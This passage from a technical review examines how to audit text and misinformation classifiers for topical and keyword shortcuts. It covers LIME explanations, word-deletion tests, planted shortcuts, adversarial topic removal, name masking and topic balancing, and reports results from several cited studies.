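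The accuracy figures are also weak. On the vaccine dataset, the network scored 69% on news, 76% on Twitter and between 60% and 63% on the other three platforms. About 66% of the Twitter posts were false before the researchers added paraphrased copies to balance the classes, and only 14 of the YouTube posts had a true or false label. A reader could not learn any of this from the three explanations alone.

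The South African reading is the sounder of the two because a test on other data supports it. A topical word in an explanation is weak evidence on its own, but it is a reason to run such a test, as Hoy and Koulouri did with political news.

### Counting the keywords

Analysts can make their reading less subjective by measuring how much of the LIME weight falls on suspect words. Alsaid (2026), in *Assessing the Performance of AI Models in Misinformation Detection*, did this with 500,000 tweets that used the hashtag #Ukraine between March 2024 and March 2025. The labels sort tweets into six types of "social noise", such as "conflict engagement" and "image curation", rather than into true and false. They were assigned with the help of 102 keywords, so the keywords are a known shortcut to the labels.

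Alsaid ran LIME on 2,000 tweets for each model and took the top 20 words in each explanation. The keyword share is the sum of the keywords' absolute coefficients divided by the sum of all the absolute coefficients. Alsaid then deleted the keywords from the tweets, retrained each model and tested it again.

| Model | Keyword share of LIME weight | Accuracy with keywords | Accuracy without keywords |
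|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, TF-IDF | 10.4% | 95.6% | 86.3% |
| Random forest, TF-IDF | 16.1% | 91.7% | 83.8% |
| AdaBoost | 10.2% | 79.9% | 68.6% |
| RoBERTa | 16.9% | 97.2% | 88.7% |
| Convolutional network | 22.4% | 96.7% | 87.1% |
| LSTM with attention | 15.8% | 96.9% | 16.7% |

Alsaid concludes that the models learned meaning and context, because 89.6% of the weight fell on words other than the keywords. That figure is only for XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees. The average over the six models is 84.7%.

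Neither figure supports the conclusion, because a word can be missing from the keyword list and still be topical. Tweets that contain the keyword "attack", for example, probably often contain "missile" too. XGBoost and the random forest take only single words and two- and three-word sequences as input, so they have little context to learn from. Their accuracy without the keywords shows that other words carry much of the same information, as in Verma's test on ISOT. Alsaid acknowledges that the six classes are easy to separate by vocabulary.

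The formula can also understate the keywords' effect. Tweets are short, so the top 20 words may include nearly every word in a tweet. If a keyword has a coefficient of 0.30, ten other words have 0.05 each and nine have −0.05 each, the keyword's share is 0.30/1.25, or 24%. But deleting the keyword would lower the predicted probability by about 0.30, while deleting all 19 other words would lower it by only about 0.05, because their effects mostly cancel.

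The LSTM's collapse to 16.7% probably reflects a failed training run rather than extreme reliance on keywords, which is Alsaid's interpretation. Its accuracy and F1 are exactly what a program would score by giving every tweet the same label. Its keyword share was also lower than RoBERTa's, and the remaining words gave the other networks plenty of evidence.

The keyword shares are more informative for comparing classes within one model. The table shows RoBERTa's results.

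| Class | Keyword share of LIME weight | F1 with keywords | F1 without keywords | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms and beliefs | 60.4% | 0.973 | 0.844 | 0.129 |
| Cultural agency | 21.6% | 0.968 | 0.873 | 0.095 |
| Image curation | 16.4% | 0.968 | 0.864 | 0.104 |
| Conflict engagement | 1.7% | 0.977 | 0.913 | 0.064 |
| Relationship management | 1.6% | 0.976 | 0.903 | 0.072 |
| Affiliation and politics | 0.0% | 0.968 | 0.908 | 0.060 |

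The three classes with the highest keyword shares lost the most when the keywords were deleted, so LIME gave a fair indication of where the keywords mattered most. However, deleting them could still do harm where the share was zero. Some of each loss may be due to a difference in training, since RoBERTa made five passes through the original training data but only three through the version without keywords.

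### Deleting the words that LIME ranks first

Deleting words can also test LIME's explanations. If LIME has found the words the classifier relies on, removing them from a text should make the classifier less confident. Vicentini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explainable AI Techniques In Language Models*, tried this with BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT. They trained four models, using two collections of Brazilian news, Fake.Br and FakeRecogna, each with and without common words such as "de" ("of"). Each model classified at least 95% of its test articles correctly.

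For each model, the researchers chose 37 to 40 articles and deleted the highest-ranked word, then the top two, and so on up to five. They compared LIME's rankings with those from integrated gradients, a method that adds up a network's sensitivity to each word along a path from an empty text to the full one.

Confidence barely changed in most cases. With LIME's rankings, one Fake.Br model's confidence fell from 0.968 to 0.960 after five deletions, and two of the other three models were also stable. With integrated gradients, confidence mostly stayed above 0.92 for three models and fell from 0.93 to about 0.90 for the fourth.

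The exception was a FakeRecogna model, whose average confidence was 0.972 with the top three words in LIME's ranking deleted and 0.497 with the top four deleted. Vicentini and colleagues take this as a sign that LIME explained this model more accurately. But a sharp drop at exactly the fourth word is odd for an average over 37 articles, so the test needs repeating on a larger sample.

Vicentini and colleagues mention two possible explanations for the small changes elsewhere. LIME and integrated gradients may have missed important words, or the classifiers may rely on so many words that deleting five hardly matters. The choice of articles also made large changes less likely, because the model had classified about half of them with high confidence, and the logistic function is nearly flat at high probabilities. Measuring the change in log-odds would avoid this problem. Deleting five random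 words for comparison would show whether LIME's choices did any better than chance.

The effect of deleting highly ranked words depends heavily on the classifier. In *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) deleted such words from ISOT articles until the verdict changed. With LIME's ranking, this took an average of 5.0 words for a convolutional network and 9.7 for an LSTM. For each network, the averages with integrated gradients and SHAP were almost the same as with LIME. A small effect from deleting a few words is therefore weak evidence against LIME.

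Siwek and colleagues also warn that deleting words creates unnatural texts, which can distort a network's behavior. This matters less for a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order.

The Brazilian study is more convincing evidence of a topical confound than Hoy and Koulouri's, in which topical words probably switched between "real" and "fake" because the labels were reversed. Words related to politicians tended to count towards "real" in the models trained on FakeRecogna, which covers 2019 to 2021, and towards "fake" in those trained on Fake.Br, which covers 2016 to 2018. Vicentini and colleagues suggest that Brazil's change of president explains the difference. They analysed only 32 explanations in depth, but accuracy also fell sharply when models were tested on a different dataset, in one case from 96% to 52%.

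LIME and integrated gradients sometimes gave conflicting results for the same word in the same article. LIME counted "Lupa", the name of a fact-checking agency, towards "real", while integrated gradients counted it towards "fake". Nobody can tell which is right without knowing what the classifier relies on.

### Shortcuts planted in text

Researchers can know what a classifier relies on if they plant the shortcut themselves. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity.

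1. They copied some of the texts, inserted an invented word into each copy and set the label according to that word, whatever the text said. Adding these copies made each dataset 20% larger.
2. They trained an LSTM and BERT on the enlarged datasets.
3. They tested the models on texts that all contained a planted word. Accuracy was at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, so the planted word must have determined the predictions.
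4. They checked whether LIME ranked the planted word first.

In two harder versions, the label depended on a pair of words. In one, a word counted only when a certain other word was also present, and in the other, the order of the two words determined the label. For both versions, Bastings and colleagues measured what share of the two planted words appeared in LIME's top two. The table gives the range across the three datasets, with LIME using 3,000 altered copies of each text.

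| Model | One word | One word, if another is present | Two words in a certain order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |
| BERT | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

LIME almost always found a single planted word. It did much worse on pairs, where finding one of the two words in every text would score 0.5. It also did worse with fewer copies. For BERT, LIME ranked the single planted word first in 98% of the Wikipedia comments when there were 1,000 copies, but in only 67% when there were 100.

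LIME was also more consistent than some other methods. A method that multiplies each word's gradient by that word's input values found every planted word in the LSTM but only 29% to 59% of them in BERT.

These results suggest that LIME can find a word like "Reuters" in ISOT, which predicts the label almost perfectly by itself. They are less informative about topical confounds, which usually involve many ordinary words that each predict the label imperfectly. Bastings and colleagues also tested only neural networks. In theory, there is good reason to expect LIME to find a single decisive word in a linear word-count model, but when related words share the weight, each one can look minor.

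Natural cases can be difficult. In an example from the same paper, four explanation methods scored the words of a film review for a BERT classifier. One method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, another gave it a middling score, and LIME and the fourth gave it the lowest. A developer could not have determined from these explanations whether the classifier relied on actors' names.

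Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews, which makes their experiment closer to the case of celebrity names in FakeNewsNet. They put one name in some positive reviews and another in some negative ones, then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify the reviews. The names appeared in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. To measure the effect, the researchers replaced the original actor in each test review with one of the planted names.

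| Test reviews | Original name | Name planted in positive reviews | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% correct | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% correct | 33.4% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. Misleading names still lowered accuracy by about four points when each name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label 80% of the time.

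A LIME audit can miss rare names because LIME can show a name only if the analyst explains a text that contains it. If a name appears in 0.3% of texts, a random sample of 100 texts has a 26% chance of including it, and a sample of 1,000 has a 95% chance.

### Whether people notice a shortcut they don't expect

Even when an explanation highlights the shortcut, someone has to recognise it as a fault. The main experiments on whether people do use images, so they are only indirect evidence about text.

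In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, using pictures in which every bird had a sky behind it and every dog a bamboo forest. When shown backgrounds with no animal in them, the network matched 97% to the animal they had been paired with, so it had learned to rely on the background. LIME and 14 other explanation methods all highlighted the background.

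The researchers then asked 54 people to act as testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. The participants saw explanations from three gradient-based methods, which did not include LIME, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The median ratings for the three methods were 2, 2 and 3 when the model relied on backgrounds, and 4, 4 and 3 when the model was sound. Most participants saw that the explanations highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the faulty model anyway.

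In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether a warning helps. They told some of their 200 participants about possible shortcuts and left the others to find them. The table shows the median ratings for the faulty model on the same five-point scale.

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
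| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map of important pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts, such as stripes | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made participants more cautious, but without a warning, no explanation method led them to reject the model conclusively. With a warning, only participants who saw the importance of named concepts rejected it, and this method requires someone to list the suspect concepts in advance.

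*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting shortcuts the user doesn't know about, and proposes a way to compare how well different methods do this.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that heat maps often highlighted a planted hospital tag in an X-ray even when the network did not use it. LIME should be less prone to such false alarms on text, because a word whose removal never changes the prediction gets a coefficient near zero if there are enough altered copies. When a network did rely on the tag, explanations of images without it did not reliably reveal this. LIME has a similar limit, since it scores only the words present in the text it explains.

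The newsgroup experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues had a better result, but its workers compared two classifiers side by side, and the faulty words were obviously irrelevant. Someone auditing a single misinformation classifier for topical words has neither advantage. The image studies are probably a better guide to such an audit, although a direct test with topical words in news articles would be more convincing.

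### An audit in five steps

The following procedure combines LIME with tests that don't depend on a reader's impression of the words.

1. Explain many texts, including errors and texts from every topic and both predicted classes. *ExSum* (2022) argues that people inevitably generalise from individual explanations to the whole model, so the sample has to be large enough to justify this. A thousand texts will show which words the classifier often relies on. They may still miss very rare names, and they can't show reliance on a word's absence. If the classifier is linear, its ranked weights help to fill the first gap.

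2. Sort the top words into topical words, source words and others. Because people do better when they know what to look for, list the suspect topics and publishers before reading the explanations. Two people should sort the words independently and check doubtful ones, such as "Hillary", against the training articles. Sorting produces a hypothesis about why a word predicts the label, but the word alone can't prove it.

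3. Total the LIME coefficients for each group, once with their signs and once without. Compare each group's share of the weight with its share of the words in the texts. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) offers a similar example using SHAP on 100 Yelp reviews. Planted words had much larger average values than other words, and the values shrank as the researchers weakened the shortcut. Totals can expose a group whose words each look unimportant. They don't measure the effect of removing the whole group, because the effects of individual words may not add up.

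4. Change the whole group and run the same classifier again, without retraining. Swap names between topics, delete the group, and insert its words into texts that lack them. Make the same number of changes with random words of similar frequency for comparison. This gives direct evidence that the trained classifier relies on the group. It doesn't show what a retrained classifier would do, and swapped words can produce nonsense that confuses a neural network.

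5. Compare accuracy on a topic-disjoint split with accuracy on familiar topics, keeping the publishers and the mix of labels as similar as possible. This measures how much performance the classifier loses on new subjects. It can't identify the words responsible, and a small loss doesn't show that the classifier assesses veracity.

Inserting words in the fourth step compensates for LIME's inability to show reliance on absent words. Adebayo and colleagues use a similar test to define a spurious score. They add the suspected shortcut to inputs that lack it and that the model does not already assign to the class linked with the shortcut. The score is the share of these inputs that switch to that class. They call a model faulty if its score is above 0.85, and normal if all its scores are below 0.1.

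The classifier in the invented vaccine example labels all 500 football articles true. Inserting "vaccine" raises the probability that an article is false from 0.171 to 0.767, or from 0.333 to 0.889 if the article already contains "shocking". Every label changes, so the score for "vaccine" is 1. Inserting "shocking" into the football articles that lack it raises the probability only to 0.333 and changes no labels, so its score is 0. LIME's explanations of the football articles without "shocking" were empty, but this test shows that adding "vaccine" changes their labels.

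The results of the last two steps can conflict. Changing the topical words may alter many verdicts even though accuracy on new topics remains high, as it did for Przybyła's bag-of-words model. The classifier can then probably use other clues that work equally well on the new topics, most likely the publishers' style. The next test would be a source-disjoint split.

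## What happens when topical words are removed

A developer who finds that a classifier relies on topical words can delete them, reduce their influence, or collect data in which they no longer predict the label. The clearest published test of removal comes from a different task, in which Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers to guess a writer's native language from English text. Topic is a confound there because people often write about the country they come from.

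### Country names on Reddit

The researchers trained a neural network on about 260,000 Reddit posts by speakers of ten languages. The posts came from forums about Europe, with equal numbers for each language, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The network classified 52.5% of new posts from the same forums correctly, but only 25.7% of posts from unrelated Reddit forums.

The words most strongly associated with each language were mostly names of places and politicians, such as "sweden", "helsinki" and "merkel". Kumar and colleagues replaced the top 20 words for each language in the test posts with placeholders. Accuracy fell to 32.8% on the familiar forums and 21.0% on the others, so the network had relied heavily on these words.

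Masking only the test posts exaggerates how much removing the words lowers the scores, because the network was trained on unmasked posts. A network trained and tested on masked posts scored 38.7% on familiar forums and 21.9% on the others. The second score is still below the original 25.7%, so removing the words lowered performance even on forums where they should have been less useful. Swedes probably mention Sweden more often than other people do on any forum. Masking 200 words per language lowered the scores further, to 34.7% and 20.8%, perhaps because some of those words were real signs of a writer's native language.

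### How the researchers scored words

Kumar and colleagues ranked words with a log-odds score that includes a prior, a method that Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn published in 2008. In its basic form, the score of a word for Swedish speakers is

δ = ln( (a + α) / (A + α₀ − a − α) ) − ln( (b + α) / (B + α₀ − b − α) )

where a is the word's count in Swedish speakers' posts, A is the total number of words in those posts, and b and B are the same figures for everyone else. The prior adds α imaginary occurrences of the word to each side, and α₀ is the sum of these additions over the whole vocabulary.

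The prior keeps rare words from dominating the list. Suppose each side has a million words and α is 10. If "Sweden" occurs 2,000 times on one side and 100 times on the other, its score is 2.91, compared with 3.00 without the prior. A misspelling that occurs twice on one side and never on the other has a score of 0.18, compared with an infinite score without the prior.

The researchers then turned the scores into a topic distribution for each post. They used the logistic function to convert every score to a number between 0 and 1, and for each language they scaled these numbers to sum to 1 over the vocabulary. They then multiplied the values of all the words in a post, separately for each language, and scaled the ten products into probabilities. A post full of Swedish place names gets a high probability for Swedish.

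This "topic" is very close to a naive Bayes prediction of the label, so it includes any word that predicts the label, topical or not. That does little harm on Reddit, where nearly all the top words are geographical. In a misinformation dataset, "shocking" would score high along with "vaccine", and in the ISOT news corpus, "said" and the weekdays would too. A developer using the method on misinformation data would have to check the list of high-scoring words first.

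### Training against adversaries

Kumar and colleagues trained the network to ignore the topic distribution instead of deleting words. The network's encoder turns a post into a list of numbers, and its classifier predicts the language from those numbers. A second predictor, called an adversary, is trained to predict the topic distribution from the same numbers.

1. Train the encoder and classifier in the usual way.
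2. Freeze the encoder and train an adversary to recover the topic distribution.
3. Freeze the adversary. Train the encoder and classifier to predict the language correctly while making the adversary give every topic the same probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a new adversary each time, and make the encoder fool adversaries drawn at random from all those trained so far.

With a single adversary, the encoder learned to store the topic in a different form, which the adversary could recover only after more training. Keeping the earlier adversaries makes it harder for the encoder to retain the topic this way.

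The researchers also tested the method on essays by applicants to US universities, each answering one of eight prompts. The applicants had eleven different native languages among them. The researchers withheld each prompt from training in turn and averaged the results. The table includes a logistic regression that used only function words, parts of speech and sentence length. It also includes two other adversarial methods. One is gradient reversal, which trains the encoder and a single adversary at the same time. The other takes its topics from LDA, software that finds groups of words that tend to occur together.

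| Method | Essays, familiar prompts | Essays, unseen prompts | Reddit, familiar forums | Reddit, other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style features only | 55.3% | 50.9% | 21.2% | 18.5% |
| Ordinary network | 62.0% | 58.3% | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Gradient reversal | 12.7% | 13.6% | 22.5% | 15.7% |
| Several adversaries, LDA topics | 59.1% | 50.1% | 46.2% | 21.9% |
| Several adversaries, log-odds topics | 61.9% | 60.4% | 48.8% | 22.9% |

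On unseen prompts, the proposed method beat the style-only baseline by 9.5 points, but it beat the ordinary network, which is the fairer comparison, by only 2.1. The ordinary network lost less than four points when the prompt was new, so there was little topical confounding to remove. On Reddit, where the confound was strong, the proposed method did worse than the ordinary network on both kinds of forum.

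### Topic that survives removal

The adversarial network still used some topical words. Masking the top 20 words in its test posts lowered its accuracy on familiar forums by 10.1 points, about half of the ordinary network's loss. Kumar and colleagues tried two explanation methods, and only one showed topical words among the top results. The words with the highest attention scores, which show how heavily the network weighted each word, were all function words such as "the" and "in". Saliency maps, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word, also listed "greece", "romania" and "finland".

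An adversary's failure to predict an attribute is weak evidence that information about it is gone. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to classify the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, which was inferred from location and wording. By the end of training, the adversary predicted race with 49% accuracy, no better than chance. A new classifier with the same design, trained afterward on the encoder's output, reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on tweets that the encoder had never processed.

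Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) explain in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that an unwanted concept is hard to remove partly when it is correlated with the label, because a predictor trained to find the concept also picks up legitimate evidence for the label. Fooling that predictor can therefore damage the legitimate evidence and leave the concept in place. In one of their experiments, adversarial training made a classifier start using a concept it had ignored. They recommend testing a removal method on a classifier that doesn't use the concept, to check that the classifier doesn't start using it.

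A logistic regression on word counts has no encoder to retrain, but it can use back-door adjustment, the method behind Landeiro and Culotta's results on gender. The developer records the confound z for each training text, fits a model that includes it, and averages the predictions over its possible values:

P(false | x) = Σ_z P(false | x, z) × P(z)

Landeiro and Culotta report that recording the topic separately and averaging over the topics greatly reduces the weights of words correlated with the confound. In the invented collection, this gives an article with "shocking" a 0.611 probability of being false and one without it 0.469, whatever the article's topic. The method requires someone to know the confound and either label it or predict it with another classifier.

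### Masking names in fake news

Misinformation researchers who remove topical words usually remove names. Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021), in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, found that names tended to predict "fake" and common phrases "real" in four English datasets. In one set of COVID-19 posts, every occurrence of "bill gates" was in a false post. The researchers used software to find the names, then deleted them or replaced them with a general label. For a person, the label could be "person", or the office or occupation listed in Wikidata, a public database. With the office as the label, "Barack Obama" in 2015 and "Donald Trump" in 2020 both become "President of the United States".

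They trained BERT on each dataset and tested it on that dataset and on the other three. For one dataset, they also trained it on claims from 2012 to 2015 and tested it on claims from 2016 to 2018. The first two columns below are averages over the tests of each kind.

| Treatment of names | Same dataset | Different dataset | Later claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.7% | 56.7% | 63.9% |
| All deleted | 76.8% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
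| All replaced by type | 77.4% | 59.1% | 63.9% |
| People replaced by office or occupation | 77.4% | 60.2% | 66.4% |
| The same, with other names deleted | 75.6% | 59.9% | 67.1% |

Deleting every name lowered accuracy by about two points on data from the training dataset and raised it by almost four on other datasets. Most of that gain came from the three tests on the COVID-19 posts, where accuracy rose by as much as 18 points. In the other nine tests, the average gain was less than one point. Masking did not reliably help on celebrity news, although that test set had only 100 articles. Murayama and colleagues suggest that occupations such as "actor" and "singer" were too rare in the political datasets to be useful.

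Replacing a president's name with "President of the United States" may also make the confound last longer. Obama's name was linked to false claims in one dataset and Trump's in another. A classifier that learns to associate the title with "fake" can keep using that link after the president changes. It would score better on later data but would still wrongly flag true stories about presidents.

Zhu and colleagues kept the names and reduced their influence. They trained two models together, a detector that reads the whole text and a smaller model that gets only the names. During training, the prediction is

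P(fake) = σ(0.8 r_text + 0.2 r_names)

where σ is the logistic function and the two r values are the models' scores. The names-only model accounts for what the names predict, so the detector has less reason to learn it. Afterward, the developers discard the names-only model and use the detector alone.

The method raised the average F1 of five detectors by 1.1 to 2.6 points on Chinese posts and by 0.1 to 1.1 points on English celebrity news when they were trained on earlier news and tested on news from 2018. Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller English gains to length, since the English articles are about five times as long and offer more evidence besides names. They also randomly deleted or masked words during training, and their comparison doesn't separate the effect of doing so from the effect of the names-only model. The relative gains were similar on ten months of data from a working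 detection system, which now uses the method.

All these gains are small compared with classifiers' losses on unfamiliar data. Removing names also leaves other topical words in place, so a classifier without "Pfizer" can still use "vaccine". *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups*, a 2021 study of models that judge whether two texts have the same author, also found that replacing names improved results on a different corpus.

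### Shortcuts added on purpose

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan and colleagues tested 14 public misinformation datasets and two they built. For the topic test, they combined eight topics into two groups, one with sports, culture, business and health, and the other with lifestyle, science, politics and crime. Each group had one label in training and the opposite label in testing. They did the same for sentiment, subjective style and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a language model finds a text.

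A classifier that used only the topic group would get every test text wrong. Across the 16 datasets, DeBERTa's average accuracy was 73%, down from 82% with training on random samples, and BERT's was 56%, down from 79%. Both models therefore used other clues as well, possibly including the source. These averages are rough, because the researchers reported the best of five runs on small test sets. With only two broad topic groups, the test also can't detect a confound within politics, such as one politician's name.

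Wan and colleagues then added shortcuts by having the language model Llama 3 rewrite the texts. The model changed their sentiment, tone or word choice, imitated writers of a certain age or gender, or only reworded them. For example, true texts could be formal and false ones informal in training, and the reverse in testing. Wan and colleagues did not add shortcuts based on topic.

As a remedy, they had the same language model rewrite every training and test text again, by paraphrasing it, summarising its facts or making its emotional tone neutral. The table shows DeBERTa's average accuracy, which was 80.2% without any injected shortcut.

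| Injected shortcut | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewording | 11.2% | 30.2% | 36.2% | 21.3% |
| Sentiment | 19.2% | 22.7% | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| Formal or informal tone | 6.7% | 52.5% | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| Simple or complex words | 6.4% | 56.9% | 33.6% | 41.5% |
| Author's age | 74.6% | 71.9% | 69.5% | 72.2% |
| Author's gender | 74.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% | 72.8% |

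The best remedy for each of the first four shortcuts recovered between 36% and 68% of the lost accuracy. The largest relative improvement the paper reports, 838%, is for a detector whose accuracy rose from 6.8% to 63.9%. Since true and false texts were about equally common, most of the accuracies in the first four rows are no better than guessing even after the remedy. The age and gender shortcuts reduced accuracy only slightly, probably because the rewriting barely changed the texts, and the remedy for these two slightly lowered accuracy.

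Wan and colleagues did not test the remedy on topical confounds, and it probably wouldn't help. It prompts a language model to rewrite articles while preserving the content or the facts, so an article about vaccines would still be about vaccines.

### Balancing topics when collecting the data

Balancing means collecting true and false texts in the same proportions for every topic, so that the topic doesn't predict the label. Elazar and Goldberg's experiment allows a direct comparison of balancing and adversarial removal, although its confound is race instead of topic.

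| Training tweets | Accuracy on sentiment | Accuracy of recovering race |
|---|---|---|
| Race linked to sentiment | 79.5% | 73.5% |
| Balanced | 67.4% | 64.5% |
| Balanced, with an adversary | 64.7% | 56.0% |

Balancing removed 9.0 points of leakage, and the adversary removed another 8.5. Sentiment accuracy fell by 12 points after balancing, probably because the network could no longer use race as a shortcut. The encoder still retained information about race with balanced data, but this is less serious than it looks because a classifier gains nothing from information that doesn't predict the label.

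Balancing a finished dataset by discarding texts can remove much of the data. The invented collection has only 100 true vaccine articles and 100 false football articles, so keeping 100 of each kind would leave 400 of the 1,000 articles. *When More is Less* (2023), a study of hospital data, found that balancing often improved accuracy for the worst-served group but sometimes failed. Balancing helped more consistently when the comparison kept dataset size fixed, which suggests that losing data was part of the problem.

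Collecting additional articles avoids that loss, but fact-checkers supply few true ones, so developers have to find them elsewhere. If all the new true vaccine articles come from one newspaper, they replace a topical confound with a source confound. Developers should therefore balance publishers within each topic too.

Balancing is also useful only up to a point. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows that balancing single words leaves links between word pairs and labels, while balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn. A logistic regression on single words already has nothing to learn once every single word is equally common in true and false articles, because the best weight for each word, including "shocking", is then zero. Developers should therefore balance only the topical words and leave possible signs of deception as they are.

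Wan and colleagues built two new datasets that come close to full balance. They turned quiz-like questions into pairs of statements, one with the correct answer and one with a plausible wrong answer. The statements in each pair, such as two that give different dates for the last moon landing, share a topic and nearly all their wording. Existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing, as expected when the words offer almost no clue and the task requires knowledge.

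### Lost evidence and leftover clues

Deleting a topical word often leaves correlated words that also identify the topic. Suppose "dose" appears in 80% of the vaccine articles, true and false alike, and in none of the football articles. Deleting "vaccine" and retraining lowers accuracy on a random split only from 80% to 74%, because the classifier now uses "dose" to recognise the topic. Verma's test on ISOT shows the same redundancy on a larger scale, since the classifier still scored 0.926 after losing a thousand words. A developer should therefore delete words in groups and repeat the audit after each round.

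Deleting topical words can also make a claim impossible to check. According to one false post in Murayama and colleagues' data, 18 countries, including the US and the UK, had asked India's prime minister to lead a task force against the coronavirus. With the names deleted, the claim is only that some countries asked a prime minister to lead a task force. This matters little for a word-count classifier, which couldn't have checked the original either, but it matters for a language model with some knowledge of world affairs.

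Choosing which words to remove more carefully reduces the damage. The workers who cleaned the newsgroup classifier chose them by hand. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, partly automated the choice for film and product reviews and toxic comments. For each strongly weighted word, their software looks for similar contexts with a different word. "Spielberg" and "kevin" both follow "under the direction of" in positive reviews, so the name probably doesn't affect the sentiment. A positive context containing "refreshing" matches a negative one containing "rare", so "refreshing" probably helps make the review positive.

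They labeled 200 to 300 words by hand and trained a second classifier to recognise spurious ones, which reached a ROC-AUC of 0.66 to 0.82. Deleting the words most likely to be spurious first could improve accuracy on texts where a spurious word points to the wrong label, such as negative reviews that mention Spielberg. They did not expect it to improve accuracy on a random sample. For misinformation, the equivalent texts in the invented collection are true articles about vaccines and false ones about football.

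The matching would be harder for news because a single word seldom determines whether an article is true, though it often determines whether a sentence is praise. Style features avoid the choice of words, but they brought only modest gains in the tests on political news.

Schwartz and Stanovsky's more basic objection is that balancing removes some associations that are useful knowledge about the world. They suggest that a model should keep such knowledge but decline to answer when the context is insufficient. A word-count classifier can similarly decline to answer when its probability is close to 0.5. After back-door adjustment, an article without "shocking" gets a 0.469 probability of being false, and a developer could send every article that close to 0.5 to a human fact-checker.
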